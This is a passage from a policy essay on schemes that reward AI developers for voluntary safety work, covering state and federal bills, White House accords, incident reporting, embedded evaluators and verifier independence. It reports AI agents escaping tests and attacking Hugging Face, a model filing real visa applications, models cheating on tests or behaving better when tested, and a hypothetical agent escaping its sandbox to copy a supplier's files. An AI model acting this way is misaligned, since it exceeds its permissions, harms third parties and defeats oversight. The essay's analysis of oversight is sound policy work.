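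Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, had a similar but stricter defence, which required the company to fix the violation as well as find it. The law mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and a company would need to check that later amendments kept the defence before relying on it.

### California's SB 813

The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, offered a much larger reward. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything the claim normally requires. The developer would have lost this defence only if the harm came from intentional misconduct,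 so even a reckless developer could have been protected.

The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit behind the idea, planned to bring the bill back in 2026 with changes, including a different type of legal protection.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models and systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The article doesn't mention a defence against lawsuits in either law.

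That omission suggests that the defence, the most contentious part of the draft, was dropped or greatly weakened, but a news report isn't proof. The verification clearly survived as a reward, and a developer can show it to customers and insurers. Without a statutory defence, the developer could still offer the verification in court as evidence that it had been careful, but the jury would be free to disagree.

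### Ohio's HB 628

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would give verified developers legal protection similar to that in California's 2025 draft. The attorney general would license independent verifiers, and developers could choose whether to use one. Each verifier would propose its own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it, and the attorney general would license the verifier only for the risks its plan handled adequately. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's 2025–2026 session ends.

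If a verified model injured someone, the court would start by presuming that the developer wasn't liable. This presumption would apply only if the model was verified at the time of the injury and for the type of risk that caused it. Verification for cybersecurity, for example, wouldn't protect the developer in a lawsuit over bad medical advice.

To overcome the presumption, the victim would have to prove two things by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely true than not. The victim would first have to show that the developer was reckless or worse, misled the verifier, failed to tell it about new risks, or ignored its instructions. Ordinary carelessness alone would not be enough. The victim would also have to show that this conduct caused the injury.

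The duty to tell the verifier about new risks is a good feature because a developer that hides a problem risks losing its legal protection. But the victim would have to find out what the developer knew and what it told the verifier, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

The presumption would also reduce a verified developer's financial incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose each injury leads to a $10 million claim, and victims have a 50 percent chance of winning under ordinary law but a 10 percent chance against a verified developer. Each injury then costs the developer $5 million on average without verification and $1 million with it. Saving $4 million per injury is a strong reason to get verified, but a verified developer has only a fifth as much to gain from preventing an injury, leaving aside harm to its reputation. Safety would therefore depend heavily on what the verifier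 requires.

The verifier has strong reasons to be strict, because the attorney general must revoke its licence if a model it verified causes a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent. The only exception is when the public interest justifies giving the verifier a chance to correct the problem first. Read literally, this rule could close a verifier over one serious injury among millions of users. That might make verifiers careful, or it might lead them to avoid difficult clients and dispute that a model caused any harm. The injured person would gain nothing from the revocation, because the model was still verified when the injury happened.

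Other parts of the bill would make it easier for verifiers to be lenient. Developers could shop around for a licensed verifier, and the bill leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the attorney general. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited reported only about a third of violations. An Ohio verifier could also change its standards as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. After an objection, the verifier would have 30 days to revise its plan, so a weak standard could be in use for about seven months.

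### Arguments over protection for verified developers

Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certification wouldn't remove all risk, but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". Supporters also like that states can adopt the idea without waiting for Congress. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that insurers know too little about AI systems to price the risk, and that licensed verifiers working to auditable standards could give them the information they lack. An insurer that charges safer developers less would itself be rewarding safety, and would lose money if it trusted bad audits.

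The insurance argument supports verification but not necessarily a legal shield, because insurers could use a verifier's findings even if those findings didn't limit what victims could recover.

Critics can point out that the tests are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle but warns that reliable tests of what assessors want to know are very hard to build. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. If a verifier's tests don't predict harm, Ohio's presumption would still protect developers who pass them.

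Other proposals would increase developers' liability instead. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. A developer that released its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that liability gives companies more reason to prevent attacks by their own AI agents.

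Evidence from other fields favors the critics of a shield as strong as Ohio's. Complete immunity for self-reported violations was associated with more pollution in US states, and certificates reduced injuries in Canada only where the audits were demanding. AI verifiers have no comparable record yet.

### The RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from some civil lawsuits if they publish information about their products. The immunity would cover a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes how the developer trained and tested the product and what its limits are. The specification includes the hidden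 instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product can fail.

The bill's rationale is that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, and can do so only if developers disclose how the tools work. Some of the conditions for immunity are fairly demanding. A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, would have to justify each redaction in writing, and would lose immunity if it had acted recklessly.

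No outside body would check the documents before the immunity applied. A court would look at them only after someone had been hurt and had sued. The bill requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so thin model cards might be enough if every developer published them.

The rule on updates also leaves a gap. If a developer discovered on March 1 that its product sometimes recommended a fatal dose, it would have until March 31 to update its documents. A patient injured on March 15 could sue the developer only by showing that it had been reckless. If the developer missed the deadline, it would then lose immunity only for harm caused by the missing update. The patient would probably never have seen the model card and would be left to sue the doctor, who may have had no warning.

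### The FRONTIER Act

The other prominent federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, relies on mandatory duties. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted it in July 2026. It would require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

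Licensed verifiers would assess the very largest developers. A verifier could keep its licence after a model failed if the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing. It is more sensible than Ohio's bill, under which a verifier that gave a clear warning could lose its licence just like one that noticed nothing.

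### The White House's voluntary arrangements

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government for testing before release. The testers include the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Developers may learn about dangerous flaws and earn some goodwill, but the arrangement offers no obvious legal reward. The centre's independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

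In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The reward was mostly publicity. The administration then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord. Its chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The chemical industry tried something similar with Responsible Care, and its association went years without expelling a member for falling short of the program's standards.

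The task force's first big test came in October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

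### Who the November advice protects

In November the task force advised agencies to be more lenient with companies that report cybersecurity problems. Accounts differ on which companies it meant. Emergent, a software vendor, reported that the advice applied to AI companies and reversed October's threats. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) described it as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

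The Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) supports neither account. It describes two separate topics at the November 12 meeting, only the second of which involved legal protection. Michael discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could come forward about attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

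A later summary of the recommendations fits this reading. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a CSIS newsletter, reports that the task force wanted to limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The task force also urged agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

The advice was therefore meant for companies that had been attacked, and it didn't reverse October's demand. Who counts as a victim matters in the summer's best-known incident, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for protection. OpenAI was mainly the source of the attack, but its models had also compromised parts of its own research systems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Agencies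 will need to decide whether a developer in that position can report itself as a victim and get leniency for the harm its model did to others.

A presidential memo in December tells agencies to review their policies so that people and companies can voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents with less legal risk, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on Bloomberg's, describes the memo. An official said companies would still be responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

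The memo is worded broadly enough that some AI developers may qualify, but it doesn't itself protect anyone. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have 12 months to act. November's advice also included a 12-month period, but that was how long the leniency should last. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on December 11.

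### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Legal status, December 2026 | Act rewarded | Reward | Checker | How a developer loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In force; signing is optional | Signing and following the code | Simpler proof of compliance, possibly smaller fines | EU AI Office | Leaving or breaking the code |
| Texas AI law | In force | Finding its own violation by testing or review | Defence against the state's penalties | Attorney general and courts | Failing to show that it found the violation in an approved way |
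| Colorado AI law, 2024 text | Start postponed to June 2026; later amendments need checking | Finding and fixing a violation while following a risk framework | Defence against state enforcement | Attorney general and courts | Not fixing the violation or not following a framework |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Passing an independent assessment | Verification; no legal defence confirmed | Independent verifiers | Depends on the final rules |
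| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Passing and keeping verification | Presumption against liability | Verifiers licensed by the attorney general | Revocation, or proof in court of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
| RISE Act | Bill | Publishing a model card and specification | Immunity when professionals use the product | Courts, after harm | Recklessness, or a missed update that causes harm |
| June 2026 order | In force; sharing is optional | Sharing models before release | No clear legal reward | Federal testers | Nothing clear to lose |
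| September 2026 accord | Non-binding | Promising controls, audits and board oversight | Publicity | None settled | No penalty for breaking it |
| December 2026 memo | Instruction to agencies | Reporting cyber vulnerabilities and incidents | Reduced liability, once agencies act | Each agency | Depends on each agency's rules |

The schemes with the most independent checking are still bills or newly signed laws. None of the schemes clearly rewards a developer for telling a US regulator that its own model has harmed someone else.

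### How developers have kept unrewarded promises

Governments would have little reason to offer rewards if developers reliably kept their voluntary promises without them. The best measure of whether they do is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

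The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. Companies scored worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The other five, which disclosed something on this topic, must therefore have averaged about 54 percent, only about the same as the average across all the commitments.

The study shows that outsiders couldn't confirm about half of what the companies had promised. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and a zero may mean only that a company said nothing. The study also had no comparison group or earlier data, so a high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything.

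Developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies revealed a series of similar escapes by AI agents, often weeks or months after they happened. The Express Tribune reports that the companies disclosed some of them only after independent researchers had found them. Companies still decide what, when and how to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications its model had filed in May and August, but not until October.

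In 2023, Anthropic made a much more expensive promise, to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that scientists couldn't yet say clearly when a model had become dangerous enough to require a pause, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards were beyond what one company could achieve. It promised instead to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

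The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. A critic can fairly say that the company dropped the commitment as the chance of having to honour it grew. Anthropic did at least announce the change and give its reasons, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it.

None of the rewards now on offer would have made much difference to that decision. If delaying a new model by three months costs a developer $1 billion, an expected saving of about a million euros a year on European fines won't persuade it to wait. Legal immunity could be worth far more, but the Ohio and RISE bills would give a developer that held back a dangerous model no more immunity than one that had no dangerous model.

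## Designing a scheme for AI developers

Letting outsiders examine unreleased models, or reporting an accident it could have hidden, burdens a developer far less than delaying a new model, so a smaller reward might be enough to persuade it. Before offering a reward, a regulator has to establish what the law already requires, which acts beyond that qualify, what the reward is, who checks that developers have done those acts, and how a developer loses the reward.

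### The legal floor

California, Illinois and New York have similar laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois uses the same two thresholds (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). New York moved its law closer to California's in March 2026 but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

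| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

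The scheme should not reward a large developer for publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, following it, or summarising its risk assessments when it releases a model, because the law already requires all three. An independent audit of whether the developer follows its framework could earn a reward in 2027. From 2028, any large developer operating in Illinois will need that audit, so the scheme should announce in advance that this reward will end.

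SB 53 also fines developers that break their own frameworks, so a company with an ambitious framework is legally required to do more than a company with a vague one. If the scheme rewarded whatever went beyond a company's own framework, it would reward the company with the vague framework for work that the other is already required to do. The regulator can avoid this by using the same list of compulsory acts for every company.

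The laws leave most room for voluntary work in incident reporting, because they define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. In California, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed almost certainly don't count. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would count only if it involved that kind of deception or did enormous damage.

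### How AI developers differ from factories

Most of the evidence on voluntary programmes comes from fields with hundreds or thousands of sites, but only six companies signed the White House accord. With so few members, a regulator can't average out the effects of chance on their results, and expelling one developer would be national news.

The worst harms are also too rare to use as a measure. Suppose six developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of five years without one is 74 percent, and it would be 97 percent if each developer's risk were ten times lower. A regulator that saw no catastrophe in five years would therefore learn very little about which risk it faced. Rewarding developers for having no incidents would do more harm than good, since it would mostly encourage them to hide small ones.

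Test results go out of date quickly. OSHA reviews most VPP sites every three to five years, and an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. A certificate should therefore cover one version of a model and lapse when the developer substantially changes it. SB 53 lets each developer set its own criteria for when a change is substantial enough to require a new report. If a reward depended on that judgement, the developer would have a reason to call every change minor, so the verifier should decide which changes are substantial.

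A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Nursing home managers deliberately brought in extra staff around inspections, but a model could behave better during tests without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. An unsafe model could then pass an audit even if the developer and the auditor were both honest, so penalties for lying would not help. The verifier needs to see how the model behaves in ordinary work inside the company, and to read its raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem.

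The last difference is secrecy. In Gujarat, an engineering college could repeat an auditor's measurement at the same chimney. Much of the evidence about an AI model would help attackers or competitors if published, so outsiders often have to accept the verifier's account of documents they can't see.

### What an outside measure can support

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

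These scores are more useful than most of what companies disclose about safety because the developers didn't produce them. A gap between 1 percent and 50 percent is also unlikely to be luck. A regulator could reasonably ask the developers with the worst scores for an explanation and send verifiers to them first. Google's two scores differ by almost 55 points, which is another reason to certify models rather than companies.

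The small gaps mean much less. If Gray Swan ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 percent. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between Astra and Fable, and replacing that scenario could reverse their order.

The tracker also can't measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. A model that never cheats might still help someone make a weapon. If a regulator rewarded low scores, developers would train their models on similar scenarios, and the scores would improve faster than behaviour elsewhere. To use such a test for rewards, a regulator would have to keep the scenarios secret, change them often, and find out whether the tester earned money from the companies it ranked. Until then, the score is better used to decide what to investigate.

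### Which acts to reward

Giving outside evaluators access before release is the best candidate for a reward. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that developers use internally and haven't released. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it benefits from the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

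Giving evaluators access is too vague a standard to reward, since a developer could meet it with a desk and a few documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, evaluators could disprove "Our software monitors every AI agent that can change our code", but not "We take monitoring seriously". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, suggests starting with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

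The scheme should also reward firms for reporting incidents below the legal threshold, but the reward shouldn't grow with the number of reports. Firms that used the EPA's Audit Policy disclosed mostly paperwork violations, and AI developers could easily report many trivial incidents. The regulator can avoid that problem by reducing the penalty for a reported incident and offering no bonus for volume. It can also make membership conditional on reporting certain important kinds of near miss, such as a model leaving its test environment.

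Published safety research is the weakest of the three. A verifier can confirm that a paper exists, but can't easily tell whether it made anything safer or whether the company would have published it anyway. Developers also have other reasons to publish, including recruitment and reputation. If a regulator does reward research, it could choose work that others can use and check, such as a test that independent researchers have reproduced.

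The scheme should reward developers after they act, not when they promise to. In September 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot it announced two months later appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. A regulator that had rewarded the September pledge would have credited OpenAI with more access than the pilot offered, though OpenAI may yet widen it.

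### What to give, and what it never covers

A reduction in state fines is easy to offer but worth little. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer that expects a 5 percent chance of a fine each year would save at most $50,000 a year on average. That might affect whether a developer reports something, but it won't pay for months of outside access.

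Fewer inspections would be a poor reward even if states inspected AI developers regularly, because the scheme exists to let outsiders see more of what developers do. Rewarding firms with public recognition can make a regulator reluctant to act against those it has praised. California guards against this in its law on independent verifiers. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to announce prominently that it isn't endorsing any AI model.

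Protection from lawsuits could be worth far more, but injured people would bear the losses. California was cautious here too, and dropped the defence that was in the 2025 draft. Under the final text, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from AI can treat an audit that met the state's standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A careful developer can use its audit to help persuade a jury, but a victim can still win by showing that the audit missed something.

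Money is the most promising reward because it changes neither inspections nor victims' rights. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes, and Illinois has a similar charge. A state could create a larger levy and return part of it to developers that qualify, much as Alberta refunds insurance premiums to certified employers. This would need new legislation, and developers that didn't participate could fairly call it a tax. But the size of the reward would be public, and the regulator could stop paying it from one month to the next.

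Whatever the reward, the law should say what it never covers:

- compensation for people or companies that a model harms
- penalties for deliberate or reckless conduct
- penalties for hiding an incident or misleading a verifier
- penalties for incidents that cause death or serious injury
- any duty to give regulators or verifiers access.

These limits matter because complete immunity was associated with more pollution in US states.

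### What evaluators could see and publish in 2026

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in autumn 2026 show which terms matter. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, has six staff working inside Anthropic. Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace and lets them use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

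| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Public reports, in which Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

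Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about these terms, warning that its team's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise from internal use, the public won't see some of the most important results. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but leaves the decision with people responsible for OpenAI.

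Other parts of Transluce's agreement are worth copying. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Under these terms, a developer can still refuse access, but the refusal becomes public. Apollo has also secured the right to explain its limits, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

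Anthropic's terms are stronger on both access and publication. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't block METR's conclusions. But even a limited power to redact can leave readers with little to check. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

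Anthropic's public statement was not false, but only someone with the private figures could have questioned its wording, and METR did. This supports deep access. But readers still had to trust METR, because the evidence stayed private.

A scheme can limit the damage from secrecy by letting developers remove only a few kinds of information from a report, such as details that would help an attacker, and by having someone other than the developer settle disputes. It can also require a statement like the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Developers may need time to repair a weakness before a report describes it, and OpenAI requests this in its principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A fixed limit, such as 60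 days, would stop developers from using the repair period to delay bad news.

### Choosing and paying the verifier

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. The Illinois law bars financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and both Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the result. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor can still hope that the developer will hire it again next year. Gujarat had this problem before the experiment assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund.

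Working without pay doesn't make an evaluator independent of the developer either. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

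OpenAI's credits weren't a fee, since METR used them up doing the work, and OpenAI deserves some recognition for helping to investigate itself. But an investigation of this size would be hard to repeat if the next developer declined to pay, and an evaluator that needs such help again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A levy could easily replace the gift, since $400,000 split among eight large developers is $50,000 each.

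The choice of model is a separate problem that money won't fix. A model that analyses the records of closely related models may miss the same things they do, or treat their odd behaviour as normal. METR may have had good reasons to use such a model, including the volume of records. A verifier could have people, or another company's model, repeat the analysis on a random fifth of the records. At the same cost per record, this would add about $80,000.

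Before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges added that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

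The last objection is the easiest to answer. If access is a condition of the reward, a developer that withdraws it loses money and has to explain why. The other objections are harder because the people who understand these systems mostly know one another. The regulator can require verifiers to disclose relationships and not to assign staff to companies where they have recently worked or have close friends. It can also send a second verifier to repeat part of the work.

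Random assignment is still possible with very few verifiers. If the state has approved four and conflicts of interest rule out two of them for a given developer, a draw between the remaining two still prevents the developer from choosing the more lenient one. The verifier could then stay for three years, because learning a developer's systems takes months. The developer would have no power to dismiss it. The state should also be able to withdraw a verifier's approval for poor security, since a careless verifier might let someone steal a dangerous model, a kind of risk that pollution auditors don't create.

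### How much to check, and when to suspend

In a programme with thousands of members, a regulator can audit a random fifth of them each year. With six or eight members, that would mean one or two audits a year, and some developers would go years without one. It makes more sense to assign a verifier to every developer and check a random selection of its claims.

Suppose a developer makes 40 claims, the verifier examines 10 of them closely each year, and a close examination exposes a false claim four times out of five. A single false claim then has a 20 percent chance of being exposed that year. A developer with three false claims has about a 50 percent chance of having at least one exposed, so systematic lying is much riskier than a single lie.

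Checking a sample of claims deters lying only when the gain from a lie is modest. If a developer caught lying loses the gain plus $20 million, the verifier must check about 21 percent of claims to deter a false claim worth $4 million. But if the false claim allows a model release a month early, and that month is worth $100 million, the required rate is 104 percent, so even checking every claim wouldn't deter the lie. For claims that decide whether a release can go ahead, the regulator needs a much larger penalty or a law that forbids release until the check is complete.

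The rules for suspension can follow those for other industries, with a few additions. Rewards should stop automatically if a developer conceals an incident, blocks access it agreed to give, or uses a substantially changed model without the tests it promised. They should also stop if a model behaves much worse in ordinary use than in tests. That may be nobody's fault, so regulators should investigate before imposing any penalty.

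If the verifier leaves when a developer loses its membership, outsiders can no longer see what the company is doing just when they have most reason to look. This danger is less serious in a factory programme. The agreement a developer signs on joining should require it to keep hosting the verifier for a year after a suspension or removal.

### One developer's path through a scheme

The following scheme and all its figures are invented. A state charges large developers 0.1 percent of their revenue and refunds 60 percent of that charge to those that join the scheme. The rest pays for verifiers, their computing and repeat checks. Corvane, a developer with $20 billion in revenue, pays $20 million a year. As a member, it would get back $12 million of that, at $1 million a month. Preparing records, securing a workspace and keeping its claims true would cost it $7 million, so it would gain $5 million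 a year by joining honestly.

**Entry.** Corvane applies in January with 40 claims that go beyond the legal minimum. The state strikes out any that the law already requires, and Corvane replaces them. The state then picks a verifier by lot, who checks all 40 claims before any money changes hands. Corvane claims to monitor all its internal AI agents, but the verifier finds that the monitoring covers only 70 percent of their work. Corvane closes the gap in April, and the refunds start in May. Unlike the firms that joined 33/50 by sending a letter, Corvane has to improve its monitoring before the refunds start.

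In September one of Corvane's agents gets out of a test environment and copies files from a supplier's server. Nobody is hurt, the supplier loses $200,000, and the agent doesn't deceive anyone at Corvane, so the law doesn't require a report. But Corvane has broken its own framework and could be fined $1 million. It reports the incident within two days, and the state cuts the fine by 75 percent, to $250,000. Corvane also pays the supplier the full $200,000. The state sends the other developers a description of the fault without naming Corvane.

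The discount alone wouldn't have led Corvane to report. If it were outside the scheme and had a 10 percent chance of being found out, staying silent would cost it $120,000 on average, while reporting would cost $450,000 even with the discount. As a member, it has a verifier reading its records, which might raise the chance to 30 percent. If caught, it would also be removed from the scheme, fined $10 million and banned for two years, which would cost it another $10 million in lost gains. Staying silent would then cost $6.4 million on average, far more than reporting.

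The following January, the verifier audits ten claims chosen at random. One is that Corvane repeats its safety tests whenever it substantially changes a model in internal use. Corvane's safety records show tests after all nine changes that year. The verifier compares these records with the company's computing bills, which Corvane keeps for other purposes, and finds that two of the tests never ran.

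**A suspension.** The refunds stop that day. A public notice states that the suspension is automatic and the investigation isn't finished. An official who doesn't run the scheme takes over the case and concludes in March that a manager recorded the tests as complete to keep a project on schedule. Corvane has received $8 million in refunds since May and must return the $2 million for November and December, because the first false entry dates from November. It also pays the $10 million fine, loses its membership for two years, and hosts the verifier for another year without a refund.

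If the state accepted the excuse that one manager acted alone, companies would benefit from not checking their managers' records closely. Corvane will offer this excuse, and it may be true, but the company could have kept its membership by checking its own records and reporting the false entries before the audit.

Skipping all the repeat tests would have saved Corvane $4 million a year. With a 20 percent chance of exposure and $20 million to lose, cheating would have cost it $0.8 million more than it gained on average, even before it returned any refunds. That margin is thin, and the possible loss may not deter a manager at all if he cares about a deadline and won't personally pay the fine. Corvane therefore also has to give its managers their own reasons to keep honest records.

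### Should rewards replace mandates?

The best argument for relying on rewards is that nobody yet knows what to require. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, AI changes so quickly that regulating early may lock in a bad practice, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Developers also hold much of the relevant expertise. Under a voluntary scheme, regulators can try an approach with three companies and drop it a year later, which is much harder with a statute.

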